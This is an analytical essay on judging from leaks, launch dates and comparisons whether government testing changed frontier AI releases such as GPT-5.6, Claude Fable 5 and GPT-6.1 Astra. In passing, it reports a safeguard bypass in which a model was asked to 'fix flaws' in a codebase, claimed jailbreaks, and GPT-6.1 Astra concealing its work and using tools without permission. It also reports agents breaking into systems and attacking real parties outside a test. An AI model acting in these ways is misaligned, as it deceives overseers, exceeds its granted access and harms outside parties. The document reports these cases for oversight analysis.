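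A document is usually better evidence than a recollection because it records the exact wording and the date. It is especially useful if its author wrote it before knowing the outcome. But an internal memo proves only what its author told the staff.

Finally, someone may confirm or deny the story on the record. Comparing the statement claim by claim with the leak is useful because a company may confirm an event without confirming the reason for it, and an official may dispute one word of a story without addressing the rest.

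### The leaks about GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 release is a good case for these tests because the main claims leaked first and the parties then commented on many of them. By late June 2026, OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that only a small group of partners would get the model at first, at the federal government's request. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. The Information broke the story that Thursday, citing two people familiar with the matter.

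Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* followed the same day, citing its own source. It named the two White House offices behind the request, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Altman had also discussed the model on Wednesday with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

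OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June and began the preview with about 20 partners. On 7 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. Its unnamed source said that CAISI had done the testing, with OpenAI's experts available in Washington. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Smillie's (2026) *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* reported that OpenAI itself said US government leadership had given it a green light.

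The first report was a strong leak. The Information's sources knew what Altman had told the staff, and its exact quotations suggest that its reporters had seen the memo or heard it read. Altman had dealt with the government himself, but he also had a motive to mention the request, because it would be a convenient excuse if the model was not ready. Officials could have contradicted him, though, and the White House official Quartz quoted spoke only of continuing "to collaborate with frontier AI labs".

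The first Axios report is harder to grade. Its source said that OpenAI had been working proactively with the administration and that the administration was not suddenly becoming stricter. The first claim makes OpenAI look good and the second does the same for the government, so a reader can't tell which side the source was on. A reader also can't tell whether Axios had more than one source for the article.

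The many articles that followed added few new sources. McNeal's (2026) *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* relied on The Information for the memo, as Axios had. Quartz drew on Axios and Bloomberg. Holmberg's (2026) *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* cited Axios for the news that the White House had cleared the launch. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* did have its own source, a person familiar with the company's thinking, who said that OpenAI was not happy about the delay. OpenAI said nearly the same on the record that day.

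| Claim in the leaks | First report | What someone later said openly |
|---|---|---|
| The government asked OpenAI to limit the launch | The Information | OpenAI confirmed it |
| The request came from two White House offices | Axios | OpenAI mentioned only "the U.S. government" |
| The government would approve each customer | The Information | OpenAI executives said they sent a list of names and got feedback |
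| The reason was capability like that of Mythos | Axios | OpenAI gave no reason for the request |
| CAISI tested the model during the preview | Axios | Altman said that government testers had found problems, but did not name CAISI |
| The government gave a green light | Axios | OpenAI said it had received one, and a White House official denied that any such permission exists |

OpenAI's confirmation makes the first claim nearly certain. It also shows that Axios' source was well informed about the request, but the source may not have known why officials made it.

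The memo remained useful even after OpenAI confirmed the story, because Altman described the government's role differently in it. In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which sounds as if it was informing the government only as a courtesy. Altman used the word "approving" when he wrote to the staff. The memo is probably closer to the truth, since OpenAI's executives also described the government responding to the names. But Altman could expect a memo to the whole staff to leak, so it was not entirely private.

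### A political request is not a test finding

The US government changed this release. OpenAI said that it had limited access at the government's request, and the White House official who disputed the "green light" did not deny the request. This does not show that a government test result changed the release.

The two offices that made the request advise on policy and don't test models. According to Axios' source, they acted because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, while the administration was still building a framework for testing such models. Officials did not need a finding from government testers to conclude that the model was this capable, because OpenAI had shown them what it could do. OpenAI's announcement on 26 June also described GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, as competitive with Mythos Preview on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws.

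CAISI's testing during the preview came too late to have prompted the request. But Axios called that testing "additional", so the government may have had some results by 24 June. An early measurement of the model's cyber skills could have alarmed officials. A CAISI report dated before the request would be good evidence of this. Lutnick's wish for all relevant agencies to test the model suggests the testing was still unfinished.

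Other testers' results don't settle the matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, a private laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol's offensive cyber skills on par with GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. UK AISI measured a larger gain. In the comparison OpenAI published in July, the new model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two. A gain that large might have worried US officials if they knew of it, but the political situation had also changed. The government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models less than two weeks before. According to Axios, it had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

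The request to approve customers one at a time also fits a concern about the model's capability better than a finding about a safeguard. Such approval limits who could misuse a powerful model, but it doesn't repair a flaw.

The length of the preview also suggests that the release date didn't depend mainly on how many flaws the testers found. On 25 June, before the testing was complete, Altman hoped for a public release in a couple of weeks, and it came exactly two weeks later. His forecast would probably have been less accurate if the date had depended mainly on the number of flaws. The testing may still have been a condition of the release, because a serious flaw that OpenAI couldn't fix might have prolonged the preview.

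### Would OpenAI have waited anyway?

The estimate of a 13-day delay is right only if OpenAI was ready to release the model to everyone on 26 June, and one report casts doubt on that. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that people would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before launch. OpenAI announced that human testing would continue during the preview but did not say for how long.

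If OpenAI had always planned to complete two more weeks of testing before a public launch, it would have launched around 10 July anyway, and the government did not delay the launch. If OpenAI did that testing only because the request gave it time, the government delayed the launch by the full 13 days.

Some evidence supports the first reading. The four private organisations that tested the safeguards began on 3 June and continued for more than a month, into July. In the June system card, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient only "for the preview period", and it did not call them sufficient for general availability until July.

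But neither fact shows that OpenAI would have waited. The company planned to continue testing after the public launch, so unfinished tests did not necessarily rule out a launch. The June wording may simply reflect the decision OpenAI faced once it had agreed to a preview. OpenAI also complained that the government's process "keeps the best tools from users", which would be an odd complaint about a model it was not ready to release. When a CNBC interviewer said that the approval process had delayed the model by a couple of weeks, Altman did not object.

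The second reading therefore seems more likely, but not certain. If there was a 70% chance that OpenAI would have launched publicly on 26 June and a 30% chance that it would have waited until 9 July, the expected delay is about nine days.

The evidence that the government narrowed early access is stronger. Axios reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to allow only around 20 partners at launch. So the baseline may have included a wider preview. But OpenAI may have considered staggering the release only because it expected officials to want that, in which case even the wider preview would have been an anticipation effect.

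### What changed during the preview

The request came before the testing was complete, but the testing could still have changed the product the public received, and Altman said it did. In the transcript published by CNBC (2026), the interviewer asked whether OpenAI had added safeguards as a result of the government process, and he answered, "Yes, of course." He said government testers would "test and find things", and OpenAI would either agree that something was a problem and address it, or reply that the behaviour was good to have. He said OpenAI made "many changes" in this way.

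Altman's account is better evidence about findings than anything in the June leaks, because he was speaking under his own name and the testers knew what they had reported. He also admitted that OpenAI sometimes disagreed, which makes his account more credible. But he didn't name any change, and he had reasons to be generous, because OpenAI expected to go through the process again with its next model.

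The two system cards allow a rough check. In the July card, OpenAI added to its list of key points that it was taking a "more conservative approach". It wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. This could be one of the changes Altman meant. But OpenAI was comparing Sol with previous models, not with the June preview, so the stricter settings may already have been in place when the preview began.

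OpenAI's measurements of its monitoring system changed little between June and July. The system caught 81.6% of the high-risk cyber cases in OpenAI's test set in June and 80.6% in July, while the figure for biology was 94.8% both times. This doesn't rule out important fixes, because repairing a few unusual jailbreaks might hardly affect these averages.

The July card also has new sections on safeguard testing by UK AISI and by the four private organisations, and both sets of tests led to fixes. It has no such section for CAISI, so an outsider can't match any particular change to CAISI's work, and some of the improvements made during those two weeks were responses to other testers. At most, the public evidence supports the conclusion that a political request restricted the launch and that findings by US government testers then probably led to some unnamed changes before the public release.

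### Why quiet fixes rarely leak

The GPT-5.6 request was newsworthy because it involved famous people and a conflict with the White House, and it kept a product from customers. It was also hard to keep secret, since Altman told the staff, and partners had to learn whether they would get access. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that some outsiders had already used the model for months. One of them, Theo Browne of the chatbot company T3 Chat, wrote about temporarily losing access. People who lose access have a reason to complain, and a reporter can ask them why they lost it.

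A quiet fix is less likely to leak. Suppose CAISI reports a jailbreak on Monday, three engineers fix it by Wednesday, and the model launches on Friday as planned. Few people know about the fix, confidentiality agreements may bind them, and nobody outside the company has lost anything. If an employee did tell a reporter, the story would be technical and involve no dispute. Disputes over access, such as when developers reportedly withheld models from UK testers, are much more likely to become news.

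Leaked cases are therefore a poor sample of all cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 releases the government delays ten, and its findings lead to quiet fixes in 30 others. If 60% of the delays leak but only 2% of the fixes do, the public will hear of six delays and, on average, fewer than one fix. About nine in ten leaked cases will be delays, although delays are only a quarter of the cases the government influenced. Someone who relied on leaks would conclude that the government influences releases mostly through political pressure, when most of its influence comes from technical findings.

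The bias also affects what people say about the cases that do leak. A company source gains by describing the government as an obstacle, since this explains the delay to customers, but gains little by adding that government testers found an embarrassing flaw. In the GPT-5.6 case, the leaks included the names of the tester and the offices and the number of partners, but did not identify any flaws.

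### When nothing leaks

The absence of leaks is stronger evidence against some kinds of government influence than others. The following examples use the same invented leak rates and assume that reporters never publish a false leak. If there was a 10% chance that the government had delayed a particular release, and a thorough search finds no report of a delay, the chance falls to about 4%. If there was a 30% chance that a test result had led to a quiet fix, and the search finds no report of one, the chance stays at almost exactly 30%.

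A search for leaks has to cover the right people and the right period. A major model from OpenAI attracts reporters with sources inside the company and the White House, so a forced delay would probably leak within days. A minor update from a smaller developer might get no such attention. Finding no leaks is also weaker evidence if few people knew of the decision, or if the developer could give customers another plausible reason for the delay.

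It will mean even less as government review becomes routine. In July, Altman predicted that the process would go much more smoothly with the next model. By early September the administration had reviewed that model, Astra, and Altman told Axios it was a "productive process" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He said the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." The article mentioned no dispute over access and no approval of individual customers.

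A smooth review could mean that the government had less influence on Astra than on GPT-5.6. It could also mean that OpenAI already knew what officials wanted and had scheduled time for the review. Staff would then have no sudden change of plan to leak, even if the government's influence had grown.

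## Reading the timing of safeguard changes and delays

A model's launch date is public even if no one discusses the testing. Dates can rule out a government finding as the cause of a change, but they are much weaker evidence that the finding was the cause. Developers make many changes in the weeks before a launch, so some will follow a finding by chance.

### Six dates and their substitutes

To argue from timing that a finding changed a release, an investigator needs six dates.

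| Date | Usually public? | What can stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers receive the model | No | A system card that describes the version they tested, or a leak |
| The testers report the finding | Rarely | The first document that mentions the finding |
| The developer decides on a change | Almost never | A dated plan or message, or failing that, the date the change shipped |
| The developer ships the change | Sometimes | Release notes, a version history, an announcement |
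| The developer first plans to launch | Rarely | An announced launch date, a slot at a conference, a published price schedule |
| The developer releases the model | Yes | Not needed, but partners and the public may get the model on different days |

Most of these substitutes only set a limit on when an event happened. If a system card published on 9 June describes a jailbreak, the testers reported it by that date, possibly weeks earlier. It is therefore safer to record the earliest and latest possible dates for each event. The order of the finding and the decision is known only if their date ranges don't overlap, and a finding that came after the decision can't have influenced it. Suppose the testers reported a flaw between 1 and 9 June and the developer decided on a new classifier between 5 and 12 June. The report may have prompted the classifier, or the developer may have chosen it up to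 four days before the report arrived.

Version histories can help narrow down when a safeguard changed, but some record changes to a document and others record changes to a product. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of revisions in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September it corrected health test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted, and on 29 September it added an appendix about a new product. Neither entry dates a change to a safeguard. An investigator who finds a new sentence about a safeguard in a revised system card knows when OpenAI published the sentence, but the safeguard may have changed much earlier.

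The time between a finding and a fix also has to be realistic for that kind of fix. OpenAI closed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, which is plausible for a repair to ordinary software. If a developer retrained a whole model and launched it two days after a government report, the retraining almost certainly began before the report.

### Fable 5 up to its launch

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has an unusually complete public timeline, although Anthropic wrote most of it. The company launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was offered only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

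Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that UK AISI "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, and neither had the other outside teams. Anthropic published UK AISI's result on launch day, so it must have known about the result before it went ahead with the release.

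That is good evidence that the finding did not stop the release. Anthropic said it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak and aimed to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it could catch them. Partial progress by expert government testers was compatible with that aim, which likely explains the decision to release. If the testers had found a complete universal jailbreak in an afternoon, Anthropic might have decided differently.

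The finding could still have delayed the launch by a day or two. Anthropic has not published its original planned launch date, so outsiders cannot rule this out. The company wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, which makes a long delay unlikely.

The launch announcement also described unusually strict safeguards. Classifiers sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and for the time being Anthropic applied this to most questions about biology and chemistry. It accepted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. The same announcement reported the UK finding, but the order of events suggests that the finding did not lead to the strict cyber safeguards. The institute was attacking the final launch version of those safeguards, so Anthropic had already chosen their settings when these attacks began.

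### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

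The government acted three days after the launch, even though it had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before. If its own results had alarmed officials, they would probably have acted, or at least objected, before hundreds of millions of people had access. They more likely learned something new around the time of the launch.

Anthropic's explanation is that they learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. By then, the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

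Anthropic did not publish the date of Amazon's report, and later wrote only that the order "came after" the government became aware of it. At least one other trigger was possible, because an AI hacker claimed shortly after the launch to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. But Anthropic understood that someone had shared one potential jailbreak with the government, and after two weeks of work with officials and Amazon, it still named Amazon's report. A private finding therefore probably set off the order. Anyone who attributes the order to pre-release government testing has to explain why officials waited until after the release.

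### Anthropic's objection and the government's case

Anthropic objected on 12 June that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. By 30 June it had tested this, and it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. The company also argued that if every developer had to recall a widely used product over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

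The comparison with weaker models is a strong point because Amazon, OpenAI or the government could repeat the tests and expose a false result. It especially weakens the case for an export control, which cannot stop foreigners from getting an ability they already have through a Chinese model. But the comparison covers only what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's demonstration. The government may have worried that the same technique would also work for harder tasks, where Fable 5 is much better than the other models. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked only borderline behaviour, which its safeguards blocked as a precaution, and none of the model's distinctive cyber abilities.

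The government has said far less about its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted in June that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. The most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. Commerce had often sent such notices about semiconductor sales to China, but never one this broad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind. In July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation" of the risks, but published accounts of the testimony do not show what it found.

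If Anthropic is right that the finding was trivial, something else must help explain the order. Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Months of hostility could explain why a minor report was enough to prompt an order, but not why it came on that particular Friday.

### From the order to restored access

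Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company said it had worked closely with the government on this but did not describe what the government contributed. The classifier must date from the 18 days between the order and the 30 June post, because it targets the behaviour in Amazon's report and Anthropic presented it as a response to these events.

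The direction of the change is better evidence of government influence than its date. At launch, Anthropic had promised to reduce how many harmless requests its safeguards blocked. The new classifier blocks more of them, especially during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic made its product worse for paying customers to stop something it regarded as routine defensive work. It probably would not have done this, or not so quickly, without the order. The government therefore very likely changed a safeguard, but it did so after the model's release, through a legal order that followed a private company's finding.

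The government ended the restrictions in stages:

- On 26 June it approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic made Fable 5 available again around the world.

The new classifier doesn't easily explain the first stage, when Mythos 5 came back. Anthropic built the classifier for Fable 5, whereas Mythos 5 is the version with its cyber safeguards lifted. Officials were apparently willing to allow this riskier version as long as they approved of the users, so who used it seems to have mattered more than how strong its safeguards were.

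The second stage is more consistent with testing having affected the release. By 30 June, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's paraphrase. According to a press report, CAISI gave its approval before the controls ended, and the commerce secretary said the government had worked to "analyze and approve" the model. So the test came early enough to have influenced the decision, but the order of events doesn't show whether officials would have kept the controls in place after a bad result.

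Anthropic also gave the government other things it may have wanted. In the post announcing the end of the controls, the company promised government testers expanded early access, with its technical staff working alongside them. It also promised prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, a significant allocation of computing power for government research, and threat reports before publication. The public dates would be the same if officials had cared mainly about these commitments. A letter listing the conditions for lifting the controls, written before CAISI finished its test, would distinguish between the two explanations.

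CAISI reportedly considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, its testing is an unlikely reason for the order of 12 June. But Anthropic did not say when CAISI tested the old safeguards. CAISI may have reached its view before the launch, or only afterwards, while reviewing Amazon's report.

The effect of the order on access is much clearer than the effect of any test. Access ended within hours of the order and returned the day after the government withdrew it. Anthropic had already announced that subscribers would have Fable 5 at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June, and that it hoped to extend the period if it had enough computing capacity. It wrote this schedule before anyone at the company expected an order, so the schedule is about as good a record as an outsider can get of what Anthropic would otherwise have done.

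### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three months later, OpenAI cancelled a model's release just after news of government intervention. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes a Politico story, published on Thursday 24 September, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story on Friday. On Monday 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

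Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met its standards in internal testing. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the problems concerned whether the model stayed within the limits of its task and how it told users about its work. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to hide what it had or had not done, and used outside tools without asking permission. From the dates alone, someone could reasonably have guessed that US officials had reviewed the model and stopped it.

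This explanation is easier to believe because it is specific, came from a named executive, and was embarrassing to give on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI had also shown in June that it was willing to blame the government for a restricted launch. Citing a government objection in September would have been more comfortable than saying that a model had deceived its developers.

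The request is also a poor explanation for the withdrawal. It concerned which government tested a model first, so OpenAI could have complied by postponing the British tests without abandoning the model. Anthropic apparently complied with the same request and still released Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations.

Even the four-day gap is less meaningful than it looks, because it separates two announcements. A senior official told Politico that reviewing models first had been US policy "with every new frontier model", so the policy predated the story. OpenAI's decision also predated its announcement. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision after The Wall Street Journal had broken the news, and the Journal had by then interviewed Jain. Nobody has published the date of the decision.

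If a release is stopped within four days after a news story about government control of AI testing, a rough calculation suggests that the timing is only weak evidence that the government stopped it. Suppose that such stories appear at random, on average once every ten days. The chance of at least one in any four-day period is then 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. Even if every release the government stopped came within four days after such a story, the likelihood ratio would be only about 3.

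The starting probability should also be fairly low, because OpenAI often delays its own models. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests, and in August 2026 it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra after its own evaluations. It attributed only one delay, that of GPT-5.6, to the government. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest a starting probability closer to 0.25 than to 0.50. A likelihood ratio of 3 would then raise the probability that the government stopped GPT-6.1 to 0.50 at most. Jain's account lowers it considerably.

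Government testing may have had some influence on the decision. On 3 August, UK AISI had told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of a cyber test, behaviour that resembles one of the faults OpenAI later found in GPT-6.1. The warning may have made OpenAI more alert to this behaviour, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave the company a more dramatic reason of its own to be alert.

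The American request did affect when British testers receive a model. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of a Telegraph story, published on 11 October, that the administration had dropped the request. If a model launched while the request was in force and its system card has no UK results, the request may be the reason, so the missing results don't show that the developer was avoiding scrutiny or that the institute wasn't interested.

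### How dates mislead

Developers usually strengthen safeguards shortly before a launch, whether or not they have received a government finding. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. An investigator who looks for a safeguard improvement between a government test and the next launch will therefore nearly always find one.

The same problem arises over shorter periods. Suppose a developer updates its classifiers every five days in the month before a launch. If a government report arrives at a random moment, an update will follow within three days 60% of the time, even if the report has no effect. Suppose also that when a report does prompt an update, the update follows within three days 90% of the time. Seeing an update that soon then gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would raise a starting probability of 0.30 that the report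 prompted the update to 0.39.

**Shared causes.** One event can lead both a government and a developer to act, which can make it look as if the government influenced the developer. For example, on 3 August 2026 a White House official announced that the new testing framework was final, and UK AISI sent OpenAI its warning the same day. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

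OpenAI's own evaluations prompted the announcement, and the company later cited the Hugging Face break-in as well, although an observer could credit either government with the slowdown. Concern about models with stronger cyber skills gave governments a reason to test more at the same time as it gave developers a reason to slow down. The extra testing and the slowdown would therefore have happened close together even if neither had influenced the other.

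The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 had a similar background. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) placed it within a wider industry push to slow development until safety measures caught up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called on developers to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman had supported the proposal. Evidence that only the government's action would explain, such as a response to a flaw that nobody else had reported, would help separate government influence from a cause like this.

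**Changes made in anticipation.** Timing can also hide the influence of testing, because a developer may change its safeguards when it expects a test, before there are any findings. In that case, the relevant date is when the developer learned that a test was coming.

Anthropic may have expected closer government scrutiny well before it launched Fable 5. On 30 June it wrote that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach in the June executive order, so the contact began around 21 April. That gave the company about seven weeks to prepare before the launch, and it doubled its cyber safeguards staff in the last month of that period. Anthropic may have done this because it expected scrutiny, but the dates do not show that, because it already had a sufficient reason of its own. When it released Mythos Preview to a limited group in April, it said that a general release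 of such a model would have to wait for stronger safeguards. An internal plan from before 21 April with a smaller team or looser settings would be evidence that the prospect of scrutiny made a difference.

**Some launch dates were never firm.** A delay can be measured only from a date on which the developer would otherwise have launched. Developers announce some dates before they know whether they can keep them, and outsiders infer others from rumours. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes a post of 12 July 2025 in which Altman postponed an open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week. He said it needed more safety tests and gave no new date. If government testers had reported a flaw that week, the timing would have suggested that they caused the delay, even though OpenAI had already postponed the model once that summer without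 them.

Signed customer contracts, published prices and staff booked to support the launch are better evidence of a firm date than a chief executive's post, because they would be expensive to reverse. Without preparations like these, an investigator should give the planned date as a range. The reported plan for GPT-6.1 was "sometime in October", which covers 31 days, so a launch on 20 October could have been anywhere from 19 days late to 11 days early.

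## Comparing releases that were tested with releases that were not

The timeline of a single release cannot show what the developer would have done without the test, but similar untested releases can give some idea. Suppose developers make late safeguard changes before half of tested releases and a quarter of comparable untested ones. Testing then appears to prompt late changes in about 25 of every 100 tested releases, even if no official, developer or leaker has ever attributed a change to it.

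Comparing tested releases with untested ones can also detect influence that no witness knows about. An engineer who fixes a flaw after reading a government report can't say whether a colleague would have found it a week later. A manager may keep strict default settings without remembering that the company adopted them because it expected a test.

### What makes releases comparable

The difference between tested and untested releases has two parts:

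observed difference = effect of testing + difference that would have existed without testing

Government testers concentrate on the most capable models, which developers also examine most closely. This can make testing look more effective than it is. The choice of which models to test can also hide an effect, because a developer that expects a model to do badly may keep it from the testers. The untested group will then contain the models most in need of late changes.

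A *natural experiment* avoids both problems. In a natural experiment, an event outside the investigator's control determines which releases get tested, for reasons unrelated to their risk. A power failure that closed the testers' laboratory for three months would be a good example, because it would prevent testing of dangerous and harmless models alike.

### When bank examiners stayed behind

Economists have used natural experiments to study another form of confidential oversight. American bank examiners inspect a bank's private loan files and give the bank a rating that the public doesn't see, so outsiders can't easily tell what the examination changed.

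*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a lapse in the supervision of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. In 1983 the regional supervisor for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it, and the number of examinations fell by about a third. The thrifts' conduct did not cause the move, and they remained subject to the same federal rules as thrifts elsewhere. After the move, thrifts in the five states took more risks and grew faster than thrifts in other regions, and more of them failed at high cost.

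Economists call this design *difference-in-differences*, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose, for illustration, that risky loans rise from 10% to 25% of lending in the affected region and from 12% to 17% elsewhere. The estimated effect of the lapse is then 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. The method removes differences that already existed and trends that both groups share, but not the effect of a shock that hits only one region. This matters here because Texas went through an oil and property bust in the 1980s. Commercial banks in the same states can help check for such a shock, because they faced the same local economy under different supervisors.

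*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks that received different amounts of supervision, without needing a lapse in supervision. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts, and its internal records of staff time show that the largest banks in each district receive more attention than their size and risk would explain. A bank may be among the five largest in one district while an equally large bank ranks much lower in another. The paper matches such banks and finds that those with more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and were less sensitive to industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

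Both studies could estimate the effects of supervision without establishing what an examiner told a particular bank, because they compared many institutions that all filed standard accounts, however closely they were supervised. The amount of supervision also varied for reasons that had little to do with risk. The researchers worked within the Federal Reserve System, which gave Hirtle and colleagues access to the time records. But bank supervisors can order a bank to change its conduct, so we can infer little about voluntary AI testing from the size of these effects.

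### The gap in British access

The closest equivalent in AI began in early September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI. Jones reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. News emerged on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to postpone British tests until after the American ones. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. According to The Straits Times, neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented to Reuters.

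The request may also have affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026) linked it to these three models in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Kelly asked both companies for confirmation, but neither had replied by publication, so the institute may have tested some of the models.

UK AISI had meanwhile paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in a cyber evaluation of seven models acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. It reported the incident in August. On 1 October, the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation activity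 could resume. By then the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations.

Some testing continued during the pause. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the week OpenAI launched it. A study dated 28 September, listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

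The institute did test Anthropic's next Mythos model, Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026) covered its release on 10 November in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The system card has a section on UK AISI's testing, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes results from a pre-release version, so at least some of this testing came before the launch. That section of the card falls under alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, so it doesn't show that the institute also attacked the model's safeguards against misuse.

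| Model | Launch in 2026 | UK AISI testing before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in launch week, during the partial pause |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | About 10 November | Yes, at least for alignment |

Claude Fable 5.1 is harder to classify as tested or untested. It has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stronger safeguards, and Anthropic released it to the public. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic described tests of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards by three private organisations and mentioned no government tester in that description. UK AISI could test the model after its release, as any customer could, but by then the results could not affect the launch.

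### What to compare

If UK AISI's findings lead to fixes, we would expect developers to make more safeguard changes between handover and launch for models the institute tests than for untested ones. Counting those changes requires engineering logs.

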